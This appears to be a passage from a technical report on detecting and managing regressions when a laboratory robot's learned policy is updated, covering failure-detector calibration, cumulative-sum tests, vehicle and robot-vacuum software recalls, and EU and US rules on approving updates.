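Engineers can choose a threshold by conformal calibration, which limits false alarms without assuming any particular distribution of scores. In a simple version, they record the highest failure score in each of 19 successful runs and use the highest of those as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same robot under the same conditions, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. Its chance of ranking highest, and so of causing a false alarm, is

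$$\frac{1}{19+1} = 5\%$$

This 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineers might have recorded. With a single set, the true rate has about a 14% chance of exceeding 10%.

*SAFE* and FAIL-Detect use a threshold that changes during the episode, because even a successful run may have a higher score at some moments than at others:

$$\text{threshold}_t = \mu_t + h_t$$

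Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time *t*, and $h_t$ is a margin wide enough to contain nearly all of them. *FailureSpot* (2026), which builds on *SAFE*, sets its threshold similarly. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

It also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. A policy update can make them differ even if the task and the room stay the same, because the new weights produce different internal features and movements. False alarms increase if successful runs now get higher scores, and the monitor misses more failures if failed runs get lower ones. *SAFE* had to train separate detectors for two robots because the policy's weights, and therefore its features, differed between them.

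In tests, false alarms have exceeded the guaranteed limit when the task or surroundings changed. *SAFE* reports false alarms above the chosen limit for unseen tasks in three of five benchmarks. Xu and colleagues changed the starting conditions for their real robot, for example by crumpling the towel or using a green one. With thresholds calibrated under the old conditions, some detectors then flagged nearly every episode, including successes. Some of those successes were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some basis. Recalibrating helped, but it required collecting successful runs under the new conditions.

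Calibrating on more varied runs can make a threshold more robust. Rajaprakash and colleagues added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the runs used for training and calibration. On a real arm with π0-FAST, the F1 score rose from 0.75 to 0.81. Calling every episode a failure would score 0.77. The policy stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test the effect of updates.

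Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on both false alarms and late or missed detections. Their method searches for a threshold that meets both limits with high confidence and certifies an experimental run if it finds one. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every certified run. On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0% to 21% for other methods. This is an improvement, but even in the best result the limit failed in about one certified run in seven.

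### Detectors that had to change with the policy

The most direct evidence on updates comes from Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCoEvo*. They used GPT-6 Astra to study a policy's failures in simulation and write a small program to detect each recurring type. It also wrote programs that recovered from these failures, and the team fine-tuned the policy on the recoveries. They then applied the original detectors to the updated policy's failures. The table shows the share of failed episodes that the detectors matched to the correct type:

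| Benchmark | Original policy | Updated policy, same detectors | Updated policy, revised detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 97% | 54% | 96% |
| RoboTwin | 94% | 60% | 93% |
| RoboCasa | 94% | 72% | 94% |

The policy itself had improved, with its success rate on RoboTwin rising from 79% to 90%. Before the update, it failed in 21 of every 100 episodes, and about one of those failures (6%) went unrecognised by every detector. Afterwards, it failed in ten, and about four (40%) went unrecognised. Unrecognised failures therefore became about three times as common, even though the policy failed about half as often.

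One reason is that a better policy gets further into a task. In a meat-canning task, the robot learned to take the jar out of the cabinet more reliably, so it more often reached the later steps of opening the jar and fetching the sausage. There it failed in new ways that nobody had written a detector for.

Detectors might miss fewer failures after an ordinary update. Qi and colleagues trained the policy specifically to avoid the failures that the detectors covered, so the remaining failures were more likely to be ones they missed. Detection was also easier than it would be in service, because the detectors analysed complete recordings of failed episodes and used exact information from the simulator, such as whether the gripper was holding an object. The test left out successful episodes, so it did not measure the false alarm rate.

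Changing the monitor along with the policy makes alarms harder to interpret. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a learned function, called a barrier, to warn that a system may leave its permitted region. One test system caused alarms even though it never left that region. The alarms stopped after the researchers retrained the barrier, although the system had not changed. A laboratory that updates both the policy and the monitor should therefore run the old and new monitors on the same recordings before comparing alarm counts.

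### Monitors that keep learning

A monitor could instead adjust itself using the outcome of each episode. Jadhav and colleagues tested this on 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real SO-101 arms. They fitted each monitor to ten runs of one task and calibrated it on five more. Later in the sequence, the recordings switched without warning to another task, performed by a policy with different weights.

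A monitor that was never updated had an average AUROC of 0.62 on its original task and 0.54, close to chance, after the switch. A monitor that refitted its last layer after every episode reached 0.66, which means it still ranked about one pair in three in the wrong order. Fitting a new monitor at the switch gave 0.61, even with the advantage of a known switch time. The task and the weights always changed together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from each.

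The team adjusts the threshold too, but only after successful episodes. With a target of 10% false alarms, the rule is

$$\text{new threshold} = \text{old threshold} + 0.05 \times (\text{false alarm} - 0.10)$$

where "false alarm" is 1 if the monitor raised one and 0 if it did not. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one success in ten causes an alarm. After *n* successes, the overall false alarm rate must lie within 21/*n* of the target. That is about two percentage points after 1,000 successes but 21 points after 100, and our laboratory would need over 16 months to record 1,000 centrifuge runs.

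Under this rule, the monitor would stop the robot more and more often if every alarm ended the attempt. A stopped attempt never becomes a success, so it provides no evidence that the alarm was false, while each success without an alarm would still lower the threshold. The engineers could avoid this by having a technician judge each stopped attempt, or by letting some attempts continue under supervision after an alarm when that is safe.

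### Noticing that the robot has become worse

To detect a lasting rise in failures, engineers can use a cumulative-sum test, which adds up small pieces of evidence from many episodes. Suppose the normal failure rate is 5% and they want to know if it rises to 10%. The test keeps a running score *S*, which starts at zero:

$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{old}} + w)$$

$$w = \begin{cases}\ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 & \text{after a failure}\\ \ln(0.90/0.95) = -0.054 & \text{after a success}\end{cases}$$

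Each failure adds to the score *S* because failures are twice as likely at the higher rate. Successes are slightly less likely at that rate, so each one subtracts a little, and about 13 of them cancel one failure. The engineers investigate when *S* reaches 5.

If the robot suddenly fails every time, eight failures are enough to raise the alarm, which takes four days at two runs a day. A rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% takes much longer to detect, because the score then grows by only about 0.021 per episode on average. Dividing the alarm threshold of 5 by 0.021 gives about 240 episodes, or four months, though the exact average is nearer 210 because the score can never fall below zero. In 210 episodes, the robot will have failed about 21 times, instead of the ten or 11 expected at the old rate.

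With this threshold, the test raises a false alarm about once in 10,000 episodes if the failure rate stays at 5%. Lowering the threshold to 3 would cut the average delay to about 110 episodes but cause a false alarm about every 1,300. A company with 20 identical robots, each running two episodes a day, could pool their results and reach 210 episodes in less than a week. It should also keep a separate score for each type of gripper.

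The fixed reference rate of 5% helps the test catch slow declines that Qin and colleagues' rollback detector could miss. But the engineers lose this benefit if they reset the score at every release. With monthly releases, each version would complete only about 60 centrifuge runs, usually too few to reveal a doubling of the failure rate. The engineers should therefore keep one score for each version and another that continues across releases.

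### How anyone knows whether an episode succeeded

A cumulative-sum test requires the outcome of each episode. In a study, someone watches and labels every attempt, but once the robot is in service, the laboratory has to infer the outcomes from whatever information it has.

**Reports from staff.** Staff notice a broken tube but may not report one that the robot dropped and picked up again. If they report only half of all failures, a true rise from 5% to 10% appears in the records as 2.5% to 5%. The test above treats 5% as normal, so it would probably not raise an alarm for years. The reported failure rate can also rise when the true rate has not changed, because staff may watch more closely in the week after an update.

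**Interventions.** The software can record each time a technician takes over or presses the emergency stop, but the technician may have stepped in when the robot would have recovered on its own. *SAFE* reports that it was hard to mark the moment of failure when an arm froze, because the arm might have started moving again. A cautious technician could therefore make a good update look worse than it is.

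In later checks, the centrifuge can detect an unbalanced rotor, and a scale can show that a tube has lost liquid. These checks are usually more objective than reports, but each covers only some failures. A badly separated sample might go unnoticed until another laboratory analyses it days later.

**Automatic judges.** A vision-language model can look at the final images and decide whether the task succeeded. If it recognises a share *d* of failures and wrongly fails a share *f* of successes, the true failure rate is

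$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{recorded rate} - f}{d - f}$$

With *d* = 90% and *f* = 5%, a true rise from 5% to 10% appears as one from 9.25% to 13.5%. The formula recovers the true rates only if *d* and *f* stay the same. If the new gripper's longer fingers hide the tube from the camera, the judge may make more mistakes, and the robot will seem to have got worse.

Staff should therefore check a random sample of episodes after each update, including ones the judge passed. Even the small rate of human error in Toyota's trials would matter here, because it was about as large as the example's total failure rate of 2%.

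### Was it the update or the surroundings?

Every episode record should include the version of the full release and the hardware and conditions, such as the gripper, the age of its finger pads and the camera settings. Version labels help little if every robot gets the update on the same day, because the update's effects are then hard to distinguish from those of anything else that changed that week.

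An operator with several robots can update only some of them at first. If failures rise from 5% to 10% on the updated robots and from 5% to 9% on similar robots that kept the old version, most of the increase has another cause, such as a new batch of slippery tubes. The operator should randomly choose which robots to update, because a manager might otherwise pick the ones in the quietest rooms.

With one robot, the laboratory could choose a version at random before each run, as long as both can do the task safely. But telling a 5% failure rate from a 10% one would take about 435 runs of each version, or 14 months at two runs a day. After an alarm from the cumulative-sum test, a supervised comparison on the bench would give an answer much sooner.

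The laboratory could also run the old policy in parallel, calculating movements from the same images while only the new policy controls the arm. This can show where the two policies disagree, and whether they disagree more than they did on the day of release. A difference present from the first day probably came from the update, while a change in lighting might affect both policies.

Running the old policy alongside the new one, without letting it control the robot, cannot show whether the old policy would have succeeded. Suppose the new policy grasps a tube from the left and drops it, while the old policy's output was a grasp from the right. The old policy then receives images of an arm on the left, where it would not have moved the arm. Its later outputs are based on those images, so they cannot show whether the grasp from the right would have held.

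Parallel running is more useful for testing planners and monitors. If the old planner would have requested 5,200 revolutions per minute and the new one requests 3,000, an engineer can check both against the protocol without starting the centrifuge. Engineers can also test a new monitor in parallel because it only watches, which is why Jadhav and colleagues used recorded runs. The engineers could compare the monitor's alarms with the real outcomes for a few weeks before allowing it to stop the arm.

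A month after the update, the laboratory's robot has begun to drop more tubes, and its finger pads have worn. The staff should replace the pads first, since that is quick and needs doing anyway, and keep the new policy in place. If they restored the old policy at the same time and the dropping stopped, they would not know which change had stopped it.

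## What do past recalls and present rules say about updating machines in service?

Makers of cars and household robots have released updates that made their machines worse. These cases show how people notice a bad update, how long a repair takes and what can go wrong with the repair. As far as public records indicate, none of the updates involved a lightly fine-tuned robot model, so we can't use them to estimate how often a LoRA update goes wrong.

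### Cars that braked for no reason

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new firmware to 11,728 cars whose owners were testing its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Tesla gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

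The cars' software runs on two chips, and the fault was in the communication between them, not in the training of the model. One chip sleeps while a parked car is in certain standby modes, and after the update the two could lose contact when the car woke up. The neural networks on one chip then ran irregularly and could miscalculate the speed of nearby vehicles, which set off the brakes. A test that always began with a fully awake car would have missed this, so our laboratory should test its robot both after a night on standby and after a fresh start.

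Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it restored earlier software, switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, or did both. Switching off the braking stopped the false alarms but left drivers without a safety function. By Sunday evening, engineers had reproduced the fault and found its cause, and on Monday Tesla began sending cars a corrected version. Tesla counted 39 customer reports, about one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

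On Tuesday, Tesla decided to file a recall. In the US, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the manufacturer can often fix by sending new software.

### Vacuum cleaners that lost their way

iRobot released firmware 3.12.8 for its s Series vacuum cleaners on 20 January 2021. iRobot's *Roomba® s Series Software Release Notes* mention a new option for starting with a full bin, along with unspecified bug fixes and improvements. By 25 February, owners of two models, the i7 and s9, were describing robots that bumped into furniture, lost their sense of direction and could not find their charging docks, as Griffin (2021), in *Robot vacuums go out of control after software update*, reported. iRobot said that a correction might take several weeks.

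The timing suggests that version 3.12.8 caused the problems, although the release notes give no cause. The next version for the s Series came out on 10 May, 110 days after the January release, and its notes list fixes for robots that circled at random or took wavering paths. The September notes still list "improvements to 'drunken behaviors'", so some of the problems may have lasted more than seven months.

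iRobot also helped customers return to earlier software, but this did not always work. IFLScience's *Latest Roomba update has created drunk spinning robots* quotes an owner whose robot still spun around and drove off its dock diagonally after a rollback. It also recharged five times to clean an area that had once needed a single charge. Nobody has verified this report. If it is accurate, the new firmware may have altered something that the rollback left in place, such as the robot's stored map. A dirty sensor could also explain it.

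### Robotaxis that drove past school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. The new version, dated 20 August 2025, reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software already had a feature that keeps the taxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to treat a taxi waiting behind or opposite a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, so the taxi drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

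The older feature had been in use without causing this behaviour. The fault appeared only when that feature received the new prediction method's output, so testing either part alone could have missed it. Qin and colleagues saw a similar dependence between modules when they swapped new versions into their simulated robots.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, though engineers linked it to the update only later. In October, they investigated a rise in the number of taxis passing school buses and identified the cause. A safety committee decided on 30 October to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 taxis between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. Waymo attributes 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. It filed the recall on 10 December, after every taxi had received the new software.

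The fault was rare per mile driven. NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. Twelve citations in 50 days is therefore about one per 1.2 million miles, so a million miles of ordinary test driving would have had about a 43% chance of producing no citations. There were certainly more cases than citations, but staging encounters with a stopped school bus would still have been a much more efficient test than driving extra miles. For the same reason, our engineers would learn more from 20 deliberately awkward centrifuge loads than from another month of moving racks.

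### A repair that may not have been enough

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's correction had worked, because most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

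The later incidents do not prove that the original fault remained, because a taxi can pass a school bus for other reasons. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes one of these incidents, in Austin on 12 January 2026. The taxi stopped correctly and sent a remote worker a query about whether a school bus with active signals was present. The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

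In a simple count of passed buses, that mistake looks the same as the software fault. A laboratory that corrects a policy to stop it from dropping tubes should therefore record the cause of each later drop, or it may blame the correction for someone else's error.

Sometimes a company has no sound earlier version of its software to restore. Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones covered software from March 2022 to May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and Waymo did not trace the fault to one release. It restricted freeway driving in May 2026 and began to resume it on 25 June, after updating the software. In November it halted freeway driving again and filed another recall, this time over closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

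Austin's school district sought a similar restriction for the school-bus fault, asking Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the taxis would reliably obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Our laboratory could likewise block centrifuge requests while the robot continues its other tasks.

### Approving the way a maker handles updates

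Tesla and Waymo did not need a regulator's approval before releasing these updates, because US makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator intervenes if a defect appears. Most of Europe and several other countries instead approve each type of vehicle before sale, which raises the question of what happens when its software changes.

Under UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, authorities oversee vehicle software updates mainly by checking the maker's procedures. The EU has applied the regulation to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A maker needs a certified system for managing updates, and the certificate lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker must record which vehicles will receive it, confirm that it suits their hardware and assess whether it affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the maker may need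 to have the approval extended before releasing the update.

The regulation also requires a vehicle to restore its previous software, or reach a safe state, if an update fails or stops partway. This requirement would not have helped with the school-bus fault or the false braking, because both updates installed successfully.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get certain changes approved in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority for these predetermined change control plans in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

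- a description of the intended changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another

Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner, as long as accuracy on the old brands stays above a stated level. The company can release a retrained version without a new submission if it passes the protocol's tests, but a version that fails stays out of service. The company cannot use the plan to turn the product into a lung cancer detector, because that would change its intended use.

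Neither scheme covers our laboratory robot, which is not a road vehicle and, we can assume, not a medical device.

### What counts as a substantial modification in Europe

If the laboratory is in the EU, a high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, the provider can describe future changes in its original technical file, and changes within that description do not count as substantial.

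However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has changed how the AI Act applies to robots. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also moved machinery to the part of the Act's product list where sector-specific law sets the requirements, which is the larger of its two changes to other laws, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The AI Act's rule on planned changes still matters for high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants, but a robot arm now falls mainly under the EU Machinery Regulation.

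That regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* points out that the amendments did not change this date. The European Commission is to add requirements for AI through secondary legislation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the Commission has two years to do this, which leaves machinery makers without equivalent AI rules in the meantime. The objection is fair about AI-specific duties, but the general duty to make a machine safe continues throughout. Until January 2027, the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies, and it does not define substantial modification.

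Under the new regulation, a change can be physical or digital. It counts as substantial only if it meets three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

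Industrial-robot standards are stricter about small changes. The current international standard, ISO 10218, dates from 2025 and has one part for the robot and another for the complete application, which includes the gripper, the workpieces and the surroundings. Whoever assembles the application has to assess its risks and confirm that the protective measures work. A longer gripper changes the application, so they should repeat the relevant parts of the assessment and checks even if the law does not call the change substantial. Following the standard is voluntary in itself, but regulators, insurers and customers often expect it.

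### The new gripper and the new adapter

The legal test would probably separate the laboratory's changes like this:

| Change | Substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation? |
|---|---|
| Longer fingers that the maker lists as an accessory | Probably not, if the laboratory follows the maker's instructions |
| Unlisted fingers that reach past an existing guard | Probably, if safe use needs a new guard connected to the safety controls |
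| An adapter that moves tubes within the existing speed and force limits | Probably not |
| An adapter that can open the centrifuge lid | Possibly, if the laboratory has to add a lock linked to the robot's safety controls |
| Fine-tuning a model that stops the arm when a person comes near | Possibly, depending on what new protection the change requires |

An adapter that makes the robot lose its validated ability to pour could still pass this test, because the loss may create no new hazard and require no new guard. Legal compliance is therefore no substitute for the laboratory's own release gate.

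The lid is harder to judge because the danger depends on the centrifuge. Most laboratory centrifuges lock the lid while the rotor turns. If the lock is reliable, an adapter that makes the robot pull at the lid too early should not expose anyone to the rotor. On an old centrifuge without a lock, the same adapter would create a serious hazard.

The model that stops the arm needs the most care because it performs a safety function itself. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A model that adjusts itself while the robot works clearly fits this description, but it is less clear whether the phrase also covers one that changes only when an engineer retrains it. The laboratory can avoid the question by leaving protective stops to conventional safety-rated sensors and controls,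 and fine-tuning only the policy that works within their limits.

### When the customer does the fine-tuning

Waymo wrote the software and owned every taxi it had to repair, so it was clear who was responsible. Our robot has a manufacturer, a supplier of the base model and an owner that trained the adapter, and each controls only part of how the robot behaves.

Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever substantially modifies a machine takes on a manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, which include assessing the risks, preparing a technical file and declaring that the machine complies. If our engineers fit unlisted fingers and add the new guard, the laboratory would count as the manufacturer. If the change is not substantial, the original manufacturer keeps its role, while the laboratory remains responsible as an employer for giving staff safe equipment.

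The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems outside machinery. A customer who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider, and the original provider must generally supply the information the customer needs to comply.

When a laboratory uses a fine-tuning service, it is harder to say who modified the robot, because the supplier runs the training. The case for naming the laboratory is still stronger, since it decided what the robot should learn and only it knows what is on the bench. But if the supplier later replaces the base model without being asked, the supplier has made that change, and the laboratory may not know about it. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of new versions, keep the old ones available and say which tests it has run. The contract can also divide the costs between the two companies, but it cannot remove a duty that the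 law places on one of them.

Compensation for injuries follows separate rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update under its control, and a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as if it had made the product. The directive covers injuries to people and damage to private property, but not the laboratory's broken tubes, which are a matter for the laboratory's contracts and insurance.

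### Approving each update or a range of updates

The case for approving every update separately is that an update's effects are hard to predict from a description of the change. Waymo altered a method for predicting traffic, and its taxis began to drive past stopped school buses. A developer also has a reason to judge its own release leniently, because it has already paid for the work. An outside reviewer could require tests of existing behaviour that the developer did not mean to change.

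But requiring approval for updates would also delay corrections. Tesla began replacing its faulty version within two days. If Waymo had waited 30 days for permission to install its correction, it would have received about seven more citations at the earlier rate. Regulators could reduce the harm from delays by allowing emergency corrections and restricting the machine's work in the meantime, as Waymo did with freeways. Slow approval could also encourage developers to save up many changes for one large release, which would make faults harder to trace.

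Approving a range of updates in advance removes the wait for a decision on each one, but thoroughly testing the old tasks can take hundreds of hours. An approved plan is safe only if it still requires those tests.

The range also has to describe behaviour. A limit such as "LoRA at rank 16 or below" would be easy to check but nearly useless, since a correction of that size can wipe out an old skill. A better plan for our robot would allow new adapters for a named list of instruments, with the same gripper and safety limits. Each version would have to keep its success rate on every old task within a set margin of one fixed reference version, and avoid touching the rotor outside the loading positions.

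For routine adapters, a plan like this seems better than approving each one separately, as long as someone outside the laboratory inspects the test records. A plan written for the old gripper would not cover the longer fingers, so the laboratory would need a new review before adding adapters for them this way.
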